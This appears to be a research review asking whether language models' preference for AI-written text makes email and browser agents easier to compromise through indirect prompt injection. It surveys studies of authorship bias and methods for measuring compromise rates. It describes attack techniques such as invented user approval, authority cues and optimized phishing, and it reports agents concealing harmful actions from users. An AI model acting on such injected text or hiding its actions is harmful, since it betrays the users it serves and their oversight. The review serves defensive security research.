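# Experiments to test whether AI favoritism toward AI makes defender agents easier to compromise

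## What is the question, and why might favoritism toward AI matter for security?

An AI agent is a language model that takes a goal from a person, breaks it into steps and carries them out with tools such as an email account or a web browser, mostly without supervision. Agents read a lot of text written by strangers, and attackers use such text to trick agents into harmful actions. Language models also tend to choose text written by language models over text written by people. Researchers have mostly studied these two tendencies separately, and don't yet know whether the preference makes agents easier to trick.

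Suppose an agent manages the inbox of an employee in a purchasing department. An email from an outside address asks for a copy of a confidential contract, which the employee hasn't approved sending. In some trials, the agent gets a version that a person wrote in a hurry, with short sentences and a typo. In others, it gets a language model's version, which has the same sender, reasons and request but smoother prose. If the agent sends the contract in 12 of 100 trials with the person's wording and 20 of 100 with the model's (these numbers are invented), what accounts for the eight additional disclosures?

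The agent in this example is a *defender agent*, an AI agent that works for a legitimate user and must handle messages or documents an attacker can influence. The attack is a *prompt injection*, in which the attacker places instructions in text that an AI reads so that the AI acts for the attacker. It is *indirect* when the text arrives in a document, web page or tool result, which includes an email the agent opens. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation con artists use, so a polite fraudulent email is a fair example. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) attributes the weakness to the models themselves, which do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. The damage depends on what the agent can do. According to OpenAI,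 a compromised browser agent could forward a sensitive email, send money or delete files in the cloud.

The *compromise rate* is the share of attack attempts after which the defender agent carries out the attacker's harmful action. In the example, it is 12% for human-authored attacks and 20% for AI-authored ones. The *authorship gap* is the compromise rate for AI-authored attacks minus the rate for matched human-authored ones, which here is eight percentage points.

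*AI-AI favoritism* is a model's tendency to favor content or requests because they come from an AI, or seem to, rather than from a human. *Own-model preference* is narrower: a model favors text it wrote over text by other models. The distinction matters because an attacker may not know which model runs the agent. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed choices by five models from 2024 or earlier and found a shared preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for a model's own. If the same holds for attacks, an attacker could use any decent model to write the attack text.

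That would make favoritism easy for attackers to exploit. The link would also help defenders, since a simple preference test might flag a risky model before anyone runs an expensive attack exercise, and training that reduced the bias might also reduce the compromise rate. If the link does not exist, working on the bias would not improve security.

### How favoritism could turn into compromise

In the supposed chain, the agent must first detect that a message comes from an AI. It can do so from *author style*, the features of wording that differ between human-written and AI-written text, or from an *author label*, an explicit statement, true or false, of who wrote or sent the message. It is enough for the wording to change how the agent handles the message, even if the agent never states "an AI wrote this" in its reasoning.

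Some researchers already guard against this, though their precautions aren't evidence that the effect exists. For *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), reviewers checked 528 model-generated attack texts and treated common model phrasings as an artifact to deal with, because those phrasings could reveal that the texts were generated and make it harder to compare kinds of attack.

Next, the agent has to give the message more credit because of its apparent author. The most direct evidence comes from *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), which gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, along with the answers of seven peers who all agreed on the same wrong one. When the models were told nothing about who the peers were, they switched from their own answer to the wrong one in 13.3% of trials. Telling each model that it was an AI assistant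 and labeling the peers as AI assistants too raised the rate to 17.4%. When the peers were labeled as human participants, the rate was 11.8%, which did not differ significantly from the 13.3% baseline.

An AI label raised agreement by roughly four points. The effect shrank to insignificance when the models reasoned step by step before answering, which weakens the chain of argument because many current agents reason before they act. The outcome measured was also a wrong answer to a test question, and agreeing with a mistaken majority about physics doesn't show that a model would take an action such as sending someone a contract.

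Other label results are mixed. *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (2026) found models too lenient toward machine teammates, even when the prompt told them to look for adversarial AI behavior. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), however, the label hardly mattered. Researchers showed GPT-4o-mini wrong drafts for questions it could answer correctly alone. The model switched to a wrong answer in 26.6% of cases when the draft came from "a teammate", 25.0% when it came from "an unverified tool" and 28.1% when it had no label. With 64 questions per condition, the experiment could easily have missed an effect the size of the one Soffer and colleagues found, and none of its labels named a human. The result is evidence against a large effect of source labels in general, but weaker evidence against a small effect specific to AI.

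The last step is that an agent acts on text because it gives that text credit, and there is causal evidence for this. *TrustMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) built 2,000 conversations, each with two helpful replies, one that relied on an unverifiable claim by the user and one that did the same task without relying on it. It used these pairs to find a direction in the model's internal activations that makes reliance more or less likely, then shifted models' activations along that direction while they worked as agents. In Qwen3.5-27B, strongly lowering this behavioral form of trust cut the success rate of injected instructions from 33.6% to 7.1%. The protection disappeared when the researchers lowered trust only in the user's turns and not in tool results, so it depends on how much credit the agent gives to the text that carries the attack.

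This shows that credit can drive compromise. But Lasnier and colleagues changed trust in general, not trust in AI specifically. Also, favoritism would have to *raise* an agent's credit above its normal level, and the large effect they reported came from lowering trust. Raising trust had a smaller effect on injection attacks than on the other harms they tested.

### What else could explain the extra compromises

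A simpler possibility is general obedience, meaning that some models may do what text tells them, whoever wrote it. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) offers some evidence for this. It found that larger models resisted some attacks better but fell more often to attacks that imitate legitimate user instructions, and it attributes this to their stronger instruction-following. An obedient agent in the purchasing department would send the contract often, and about equally often for both wordings, so its compromise rate would be high and its authorship gap near zero.

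Authority is a harder alternative explanation to rule out, because it often coincides with AI authorship. Agents may have learned to defer to some senders and some *channels*, the routes by which messages reach them, such as the user's turn, a tool result or a message from another agent. *ClawSafety* (2026) replaced colleagues' names in an agent's workspace with job titles, left the adversarial content unchanged, and found that attack success fell by 52.5 points. Rank had a similar effect in the simulated conversations in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), where lower-status agents complied more with unsafe requests from higher-status ones.

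The four-point effect of an AI label looks small next to effects of that size. Those larger effects also make it hard to interpret results such as those in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), where models refused malicious commands from human users but ran the same commands when they came from peer agents. A peer agent is an AI, but it also has a role in the system, and the models might be responding to either fact.

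False claims of permission in a message can also compromise an agent. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026), an attacker model revised its emails over up to 15 rounds against an email assistant whose user had not authorized it to send anything. The attacker mostly invented the user's approval and succeeded in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for the unrevised emails. Although a model wrote the successful emails, the invented approval is a more obvious explanation for their success than the prose style.

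Attack quality is another factor, and two studies from late 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether humans or models write more dangerous messages. Tan, Li and Zhao (2026), in *AgentPhishing*, tested six email agents. All six caught every phishing email from older public collections and complied with none, but several failed badly against emails that an AI system had optimized against them. In *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), human-designed attacks succeeded 84.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the best model-generated attacks.

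Neither result is much evidence about favoritism. The old phishing emails came from well-known collections, and nobody had adapted them to AI agents. The weak model-generated attacks asked for implausible sums and referred to user information that did not exist. Tan and colleagues also tested model-written emails without optimization. On their combined failure score, which runs from 0 to 1, the agent built on Qwen3.7-Plus scored 0.12 on these emails and 0.95 after optimization. A model wrote the emails both times, so AI authorship cannot explain the increase.

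Even when the facts and the request stay the same, an attack's style can affect its success for reasons unrelated to AI favoritism. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) found that false content misled agents in 54.8% of cases when written in a neutral newswire style, 42.4% in a professorial style and 36.9% when presented as rumor. If models write more like a news agency than most people do, their attacks would succeed more often for that reason. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify the speaker largely by how the text sounds, and that the degree of confusion about the speaker predicts whether an attack succeeds. An experiment could therefore find that AI-written attacks work better than human-written ones because their wording resembles text the agent normally obeys, even if the agent doesn't favor AI.

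The remaining alternative explanation is that favoritism and vulnerability to attack share a cause. *Safety training*, which follows a model's general training, teaches it to refuse harmful requests and ignore unauthorized instructions. A developer who does little of it might also do little about biases in judgment, and would then release a model that both favors AI text and is easy to compromise. Across many models, the two measures would be correlated even though neither affected the other.

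"Weak" safety training may be too simple a description, though, because a model trained well against one kind of attack can do worse against another. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared a Llama model with a version trained specifically to resist prompt injection. When emails falsely claimed authorization, the version with this training sent unauthorized replies 88.2% of the time, compared with 54.0% for the other model.

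### Three claims that need different evidence

"Favoritism predicts compromise" could mean at least three things.

The claim could mean that favoritism predicts which *models* attackers compromise. Compromise rates do differ between models. In the public competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried out the attacker's harmful action in about 1% to 3% of attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 16.2% of attempts that involved operating a computer. Testing the claim means measuring favoritism and compromise in many models and checking whether they correlate. The claim would be true even if a common cause produced both, and a preference test would still be a useful warning sign.

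The question could be whether favoritism predicts which *attacks* succeed against a given defender. An experiment would then compare versions of the same message and look for a higher compromise rate with the AI-worded ones, preferably with the largest gap in the agents with the strongest measured bias. Better writing could produce the same gap, so the versions have to be closely matched.

Or it could mean that favoritism *causes* compromise, so that changing the bias and nothing else about the agent would change the compromise rate. Observing existing models, however many, will not establish this. *INFUSE* (2026) covered 19 models and 41,824 attack runs, and it still presents the associations it found as reasons for controlled experiments, not as proof of causes.

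Either claim could be true without the other. If every model favored AI text to the same degree, favoritism might cause compromises everywhere but could not predict which model is weakest. The shared taste Żatuchin found makes this possible, although the five models differed in the strength of their preference. If poor safety training caused both favoritism and vulnerability, favoritism would identify the vulnerable models, but human and AI wordings would work equally well on each of them.

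No published study seems to have measured both quantities in the same models. About eight differently worded searches of the preprint server arXiv in early December 2026 found none. The searches did not cover the general web, forums or news, so an informal experiment may exist.

*LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (Mao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this question, but it had no attacker and did not measure a compromise rate. The study tested seven models as résumé screeners and found that most favored applicants who were not skeptical of AI. It then had simulated company boards, all run on GPT-4o, vote on business proposals, some with a fatal flaw. The boards saw each proposal once labeled as AI-generated and once as human-authored. Boards prompted to trust AI approved 86.5% of the flawed proposals, and the label made no difference. Boards prompted to be skeptical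 approved flawed proposals 13.5 points less often under the AI label. This is mild evidence against a bonus for AI authorship, and it comes from a single model.

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) tests the reverse effect, that of compromise on bias. An attacker tampers with an agent's profile and memory, and the researchers measure how the agent's bias against humans changes. Bias is the result of the compromise in that experiment, so a study that measured both only after an attack could mistake which caused which.

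Four kinds of experiment could test whether favoritism toward AI makes defenders easier to compromise. Researchers could write the same attack in human and AI wording, or put different author labels on identical text, and compare the compromise rates. They could run a red-team tournament in which human and AI attackers target the same defenders and revise their attacks based on the responses. They could measure favoritism and compromise separately across many models and correlate the two. Or they could change a defender's safety training, or its bias directly, and measure both again.

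## How is favoritism toward AI measured, and do the measures agree?

Most of these experiments need a score for how strongly a defender favors AI. Some studies show a model one text by a person and one by an AI, without saying which is which, and count how often it picks the AI's. Others keep the text the same and change only the author label. A few ask models to rate their trust in people and in algorithms, or to bet on one or the other. These methods often give opposite results, even for the same model.

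### Choosing between human and AI wording

In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether models prefer AI wording. They collected three sets of human-written texts: 109 product descriptions from a shopping site, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries. Five language models wrote a competing version of each text. The same models were then shown the human and the AI version of an item, without being told who had written which, and had to recommend one. Models often favor whichever option comes first, so every pair appeared twice, once in each order.

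A model that keeps picking the AI version may simply be picking the better text. So the researchers also showed the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions to 13 human research assistants who, like the models, did not know who wrote them. The researchers counted the models' preference for AI text as bias only to the extent that it exceeded the assistants' preference.

| Item, and writer of the AI version | People chose AI version | Models chose AI version | Difference in points |
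|---|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | +53 |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | +17 |
| Films, GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | +12 |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | +37 |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | +11 |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

Some of the spread may come from differences in how closely the human and AI texts matched in content. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a bare list of facts, and the models wrote from that list. For films, the models got only the title and year, so their summaries relied on what they had retained about the plot and could differ in substance from the human ones. The product texts were probably the best matched, yet they produced the largest gap, which is some evidence that wording has a real effect.

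The human baseline is the weak point because only six human assistants judged each kind of item, and Laurito and colleagues call the comparison preliminary. If a larger group liked AI text 15 points more than these assistants did, the results for films and papers would nearly disappear, but most of the product result would remain.

In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered a published letter about the study. They agreed that larger and more varied human samples are needed. They also suggested that models may respond to regularities of AI style, without needing to recognize that an AI wrote the text, and that a halo effect may make the product described look better.

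The original study also did not rule out a different explanation. Human prose carries traces of the writer's class, nationality or gender, which models may mark down, and AI prose mostly lacks these traces. If so, the score partly measures prejudice against some groups of people, and it would change depending on whose texts the researchers collected.

Showing both orders does not fully solve the order problem either. Laurito and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that takes the first option 80% of the time and otherwise takes the AI text 90% of the time. Its overall score would be 58%, close to the 50% of a model with no preference. Llama 3.1 70B behaved somewhat like this, choosing the first product 73% of the time. Żatuchin reanalyzed the stored runs and found that order alone had decided 40% of the items in the typical run. Excluding such items moved one score by 42 points. A low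 favoritism score can therefore mean that a model barely compared the texts.

All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and the newer evidence on wording is mixed. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that models prefer AI-generated summaries to human ones, even when a smaller model wrote them, and that the preference is stronger when the two share less wording. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and models rated unlabeled stories by human and AI writers on 11 aspects of creativity. The models' scores differed significantly from people's on all 11, which the researchers attribute to self-preference.

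Haverals and Martin (2026) got a different result with literary text in *The Human-Authorship Halo*. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a competing passage in each style. When the passages had no author labels, 13 models picked GPT-4's as the better match to the style 49.4% of the time, while human participants picked it 55.3% of the time. By Laurito and colleagues' definition, the models' bias is about minus six percentage points.

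This does not refute the product result, because Queneau is a celebrated author and his book may have been in the models' training data. But a style score from one kind of text may not carry over to another, so a preference for AI-written product descriptions is weak evidence of a preference for AI-written fraudulent emails.

### Does a model prefer AI text, or its own?

Many studies of "self-preference" do not separate a model's favoritism toward AI in general from its preference for its own output. For example, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, used 2,245 real résumés written before AI writing tools became common. They had language models rewrite the summary at the top of each résumé, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and the human one. After statistical controls for writing quality, the larger models showed a self-preference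 of 67% to 82%.

That figure is the share of choices for the model's own text minus the share for the human text, so 82% means that GPT-4o would pick its own summary about 91 times in 100. The percentages in the table above need to be converted before they can be compared with it. On this scale, the 89% for GPT-4's product descriptions would be 78%.

Such a test cannot distinguish a preference for GPT-4o's own prose from a preference for AI prose in general. When Xu and colleagues paired one model's summary with another model's, most of the effect disappeared, so most of the 82% is better described as AI-AI favoritism than as self-preference. DeepSeek-V3 still favored its own text, by 12% to 15.5% on the same scale, but GPT-4o favored DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. When human judgments were used to measure quality, no model showed a significant preference for its own text over another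 model's.

The score also depended on the instructions. When Xu and colleagues told the models not to consider whether a person or an AI had written the summaries, Llama 3.3 70B's bias against human text fell from 79% to 30%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 82% to 61%. A defender agent's standing instructions could plausibly shift its bias too, so a score measured without them may be misleading.

Żatuchin found a way to separate the two tendencies in the data of Laurito and colleagues. Since the five models that wrote the texts also did the choosing, the results for each kind of item fill a table with five rows for the writers and five columns for the choosers. Each cell holds the share of valid trials in which that chooser preferred that writer's text to the human one. On the diagonal, models judge their own work. A high number there does not prove own-model preference, because the writer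 may appeal to everyone, or the chooser may like all AI text. The re-analysis therefore treats each cell as a sum:

y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ·[i = j] + e_ij

Here y_ij is the share for writer i and chooser j, μ is the overall average, a_i is the writer's general appeal, b_j is the chooser's general preference for AI text, and e_ij is noise. The term γ is the own-model premium, which applies only when the writer and chooser are the same model. In a complete table, it equals the average of the diagonal cells minus the average of the other cells. For products, that is 0.788 minus 0.775, or 0.013.

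To test whether a premium of this size could arise by chance, Żatuchin shuffled the choosers' identities in all 120 possible ways, so that GPT-4, for example, might count as Llama's "self", and recomputed the premium each time. For the three kinds of item together, the actual premium was +0.019, about two percentage points, and 17 of the 120 arrangements gave one at least as large (p = 0.14). The 95% interval runs from −0.008 to 0.046. The shared preference is far larger. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time.

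Finding no clear premium is informative only if the test could have detected one. According to Żatuchin's simulations, the combined data would have revealed a premium of five points 97% of the time, but a premium of two or three points could easily have escaped notice. More trials would help surprisingly little, because a cell's value can change when the same test runs again. For GPT-3.5 choosing between human film summaries and GPT-4's, the AI share was 54% in one run, 66% in another and 70% in a third. By the same simulations, eight models with 200 trials per cell would detect a five-point premium about as reliably as five models with 3,000. (Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and discloses that the question bears on its business. The underlying counts are public.)

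The same method gave a different result for a 2024 experiment by Tan, Sun and colleagues, in which models answered questions using one retrieved passage and one that a model had written. The own-model premium was +0.148. But a passage that a model writes about a question restates what that model would have answered anyway, so the models may have favored the passages because they agreed with the content, regardless of the wording.

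Models from 2026 do not all follow the older pattern. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) collected 90 texts written by models from three companies and had one model from each company score them from 0 to 10, with no author named. Given each judge's strictness and each writer's quality, Gemini 4 Argon scored its own family's texts 0.55 points higher than expected, GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own 0.34 points higher, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own 0.28 points lower. Yang and colleagues (2026, cited by Żatuchin) found that eight of 20 judges favored their own text over text of equal quality and nine favored the other text.

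*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models favor their own work when there is no prose to recognize. Ten recent models each picked 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, repeated this 30 times, and then rated all the selections on a seven-point scale. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the others', and a small Qwen model rated its own 0.90 points below. But most of the other judges also liked Kimi's selections. After the researchers adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness, and excluded two judges whose ratings barely varied, the average own-model preference was 0.003 points.

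Own-model preference in newer models may therefore depend on wording, and its direction differs between models. An attacker who used the defender's own model to write the attack might do better against Argon and worse against Sonnet, if these scores carry over to attacks at all.

### What an author label does

A model that prefers AI wording may not prefer text labeled as AI. Haverals and Martin also showed their pairs of passages with author labels, sometimes true and sometimes swapped. The 13 models chose GPT-4's passage 29.8% of the time when it was correctly labeled and 64.1% of the time when it was credited to Queneau, a shift of 34.3 points toward the text labeled as human. People shifted in the same direction, but by only 13.7 points.

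Queneau's fame does not explain the shift, since it persisted with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and even when one label read "written by an award-winning AI" and the other "written by a human". In a larger follow-up, 14 models judged passages written by all 14 of them, and the average shift was 25.8 points.

The label could outweigh a plain error. One of the styles forbids the letter "e", and GPT-4's passage broke the rule nine times, while the English translation of Queneau never did. Models chose GPT-4's passage in 28.9% of cases when it was correctly labeled and 63.9% when it was labeled as human-written. Some justified their choice by praising the passage for avoiding the letter. People, by contrast, chose the faulty passage less often when it carried the human label.

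This suggests that an AI label would put an attacker at a disadvantage, but Soffer and colleagues found a small effect in the opposite direction. Models agreed with mistaken peers more often when those peers were labeled as AI assistants. At least two differences between the experiments could matter. Soffer and colleagues told each model that it was an AI assistant, which may have made the peers seem similar to it. They also used questions with correct answers, and the human writing that models learn from may portray AI as more reliable on facts than on literature.

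*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) found that authorship labels had little effect on models' ratings of news comments. The study showed 505 people and three models comments labeled as written by a human, an AI or both. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. People rated the logic of the fallacious comments 3.35 out of 5 on average under the human label and 2.53 under the AI label. For GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ratings did not differ significantly between any two labels.

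Models were more biased than people in the literary test and less biased in this one. The format may partly explain the difference. Nahar and colleagues had the models rate one comment at a time, while Haverals and Martin made them choose between two passages with contrasting labels, where a slight preference is enough to decide the outcome. An agent opening an email is closer to rating a single comment, because it usually has no human-written version of the message to compare.

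Popov used a less conspicuous label, the filename. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each scored four human-written documents 152 times under each of six filenames. One filename was neutral, two contained a person's name and three contained an AI system's name. Compared with the neutral filename and the one containing "Sergey", the AI filenames lowered Sol's scores by 0.09 points out of 10 and Argon's by 0.20, but raised Sonnet's by 0.12.

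On the 90 AI-written texts, all three judges scored AI names lower than human names, by 0.11 to 0.13 points. Sonnet's effect may have changed direction partly because the comparison for the human-written documents included files with no author and the later comparison did not. All these average effects are 1% to 2% of the scale, much smaller than the literary result.

A label can affect the score of a single document more than the averages suggest. Popov split each judge's label bias into a persistent part, the label's average effect across all documents, and a document-specific part, the difference between that average and the effect on one document. For example, Sonnet scored a sample exam answer 0.75 points higher and a book extract 0.56 points lower when the filename named Sonnet's own family instead of a rival.

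Across the 90 AI-written texts, the persistent part accounted for 64% of the label-related variance in Sol's scores and 63% in Argon's, but only 18% in Sonnet's. Sonnet's average label bias therefore poorly predicts how a label will affect its score for the next document.

How the document reaches the model also seems to matter. In a small exploratory test with the exam answer, a filename naming Claude raised the score Sonnet gave by about 0.7 points when the text was in a prompt sent through one service. The filename made no difference when the text was in a prompt sent through different software, and it lowered the score by about 0.3 points when Sonnet opened an uploaded file. The test covered only one model and one document, but agents usually read an attacker's text through tools, so the bias measured in plain prompts may differ from the bias during an attack.

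A text can also be labeled as the judging model's own work. In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues labeled some sets of story ingredients "your own selection" and others as the work of "another language model". Judges rated sets with the first label 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true, and the difference had the same direction for all ten judges. Eight judges rated sets significantly lower when they were labeled as another model's work than when they had no label.

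In a repeat of the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores but lowered feasibility scores, so even the direction of the effect depends on what the judge is rating. None of the labels named a human, so the experiment measures preference for the judge's own model and can't show whether judges favor AI over humans. It does suggest that an AI label can help or hurt a message depending on which AI it names.

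### Trust ratings and bets

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models in mid-2024 to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or recommending a film. The models had no text to judge. All eight gave the experts higher ratings on average, by 5 to 31 points. The models' trust in the algorithm fell further when the researchers called it an "LLM agent".

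In the second test, each model saw ten past cases, each with a human expert's prediction, an algorithm's prediction and the actual outcome. It then had to bet $100 on one of the two predictors for the next case. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human was more accurate in half the trials, so a model that followed the evidence would have bet on the human and the algorithm equally often.

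The models favored the algorithm in all six tasks tested. They bet on it about 70% of the time when the task was to predict student performance or criminal reoffending. For heart disease, they chose the algorithm in 53% of trials and the cardiologist in 35%, and made no choice in the rest. Thus, most of the models that had given human experts higher trust ratings tended not to choose a human who had the better record.

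In January 2026 the researchers repeated both tests with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average trust gap was close to zero, and all six models gave the algorithm the higher rating more often than chance would predict. In the betting test, the newer models were much better at identifying the stronger predictor, and their remaining lean toward algorithms was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.06). The mismatch between the tests had reversed, with algorithms now doing better in the ratings than in the bets. Using the 2024 ratings to predict the newer models' responses would have given the wrong direction.

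These scores also come from the situation least like an agent's. They are based on bets on a forecasting algorithm with a track record, whereas an agent may receive an email from an unknown AI with no track record. The scores don't measure loyalty to AI agents as a group either, which *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* tests by having agents allocate resources between agents and humans.

### What a usable predictor needs

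Three of these studies tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, and their measures gave conflicting results. It chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones at least 77% of the time. In the literary test, it had the strongest bias of all 13 models toward text labeled as human. In the third study, it gave human experts higher trust ratings than algorithms, then bet on the algorithms. Whether GPT-3.5 Turbo favors AI therefore depends on the cue and the comparison.

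The difference between style and label matters most for attacks. An AI-written phishing email usually has AI wording and a human sender's name. If the biases toward AI wording and human labels both carry over to attacks, both would help the attacker. A message from a compromised AI agent has AI wording and an AI sender, so the two biases might cancel out. A single favoritism score that averaged them would predict the same result in both cases.

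Researchers who use favoritism as a predictor must therefore specify whether it concerns style, labels or trust, and whether it compares AI with humans or a model's own work with that of other models. For labels, they should also specify whether the AI label is compared with a human name or with no name, because the two comparisons can give different results for the same model.

It also needs a human baseline, with many more than six people per kind of text. In Haverals and Martin's larger experiment, models chose unlabeled AI passages 54.5% of the time, but people had chosen GPT-4's passages at nearly the same rate, 55.3%. The models may have slightly preferred AI text just because of qualities that people also notice.

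Researchers who test with pairs of texts should show each pair in both orders and report how many choices the order decided. Without that count, a model that mostly picks the first option will look neutral and be ranked wrongly against other models. Having the model rate texts one at a time avoids this problem and is closer to what an agent does with its inbox, but some judges use so little of the rating scale that differences between texts hardly show.

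The score must also be repeatable, and rerunning the same prompts is not enough to establish that. For a model like Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose label bias varies mostly from document to document, testing 50 documents once each would be more informative than testing one document 50 times. The documents should resemble the messages the defender will receive and reach it by the same route. The score must also come from the exact model version that will be attacked, because the pattern reversed in the 18 months between the two rounds of tests by Bo and colleagues.

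## How is a defender agent's compromise rate measured?

A favoritism score is useful here only alongside a compromise rate, the fraction of attack attempts in which the agent completes a harmful action. Researchers count attempts in different ways and disagree about when a harmful action is complete. Some also include attacks that the agent never read. These choices can change the rate severalfold for the same agent.

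### Attempts, exposure and harmful actions

In the public competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, participants could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The published rates are per attempt. This is the better choice because participants could hold back attacks they had just seen fail, though it may miss a few successes that nobody submitted.

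An agent can also avoid compromise by never reading the attack. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) presents BACKDROP, a benchmark that plants hazards in a simulated world of nine apps and records whether each one reached the agent. Qwen3 235B and Gemini 3.8 Flash followed planted instructions in similar shares of all runs (13% and 14%), but Qwen followed them more often when it read them (31% versus 19%). The overall rates were similar because the instructions reached Qwen in only 40% of its runs, compared with 75% for Gemini.

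The compromise rate among exposed agents is more informative about favoritism, because wording can't influence an agent that hasn't seen it. The rate over all runs is closer to the user's risk. An experiment should record both, especially if the agent sees subject lines before deciding what to open, because AI wording could then affect exposure too.

The definition of the harmful action also varies. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) notes that WASP, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, separates partial progress toward the attacker's goal from completion of it. *INFUSE* counts an agent as compromised only if the planted text influences what it does, not if it merely notices, quotes or reasons about the text. BACKDROP counts an injected action even if the agent later undoes it.

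In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. A program checked the action, and a language model then judged the reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but hid it in only about half of those, so its published rate was 8.5%. The 16% is the relevant figure for the compromise rate, because if the purchasing agent sends out the confidential contract, the company is harmed whether or not the agent admits it.

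A language model used as the judge may share the bias under study. *INFUSE* scored each run twice, once with a program that checked for traces such as altered files and once with GPT-4o-mini, which read the record of the run. The average compromise rate was 15.4% with the program and 19.6% with the judge, but the program's rate was sometimes higher, as it was for GPT-5.4 (19.6% against 12.6%). In a blinded comparison, GPT-4o-mini agreed only moderately with human raters (a kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and tended to miss compromises. A committee of three models from different companies did much better, with a kappa of 0.92.

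GPT-4o-mini was also 2.4 points more lenient toward models from its own family, which is a small difference, but an authorship gap might be small too. The competition's organizers withheld the attacker's text from the judging model, which would also prevent the judge from reacting to the author's style. Lia and Dipta used a program to determine every verdict. Two language models then checked 200 runs, and their verdicts matched the program's in at least 95% of the comparisons.

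### One attempt or many

An attacker who can send one email faces different odds from an attacker who can send a hundred. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For the purchasing agent's invented rates of 12% and 20%, the formula gives these results:

| Attempts allowed | Human wording | AI wording | Authorship gap in points |
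|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 20% | 8 |
| 10 | 72% | 89% | 17 |
| 30 | 98% | 100% | 2 |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

So the same agent could appear to have a gap of 8 points, 17 points or none. An experiment on authorship should report the success rate per attempt. If it also reports the other figures, it should state how many attempts they cover.

The formula also holds only if all targets are equally hard, which is rarely true. Suppose two agents each give in to 2% of attempts. The first fails 2% of the time in every scenario, so an attacker with 100 attempts at one scenario has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The second always fails in two scenarios out of 100 and never in the others, so extra attempts don't help the attacker. Evaluators can distinguish these agents only by running the same attack repeatedly.

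*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity that depends on the attacker's goals and resources, the criterion for success and how attempts are combined. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. The paper gives the analogy of a drug trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. A larger sample would not fix that comparison, and comparing one study's single-attempt rate with another's best-of-many-attempts rate has the same flaw.

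### What the public competitions measured

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the larger of two recent competitions, which ran for a month in spring 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to compromise 22 models in 44 scenarios, for prizes worth $171,800. They succeeded more than 62,000 times and compromised every model in every type of scenario.

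Dividing successful attacks by attempts gives a compromise rate of 3.4%. The study instead divides by user sessions and reports an average of 12.7%. A session can contain several attempts, which may explain much of the difference. The study's average was 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct chat attacks.

The organizers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. With one query per scenario, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With 10 queries, most models approached 100%, and by 100 queries nearly all had failed in nearly every scenario. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so these rates apply to an attacker with a stock of proven methods rather than to a typical stranger's email.

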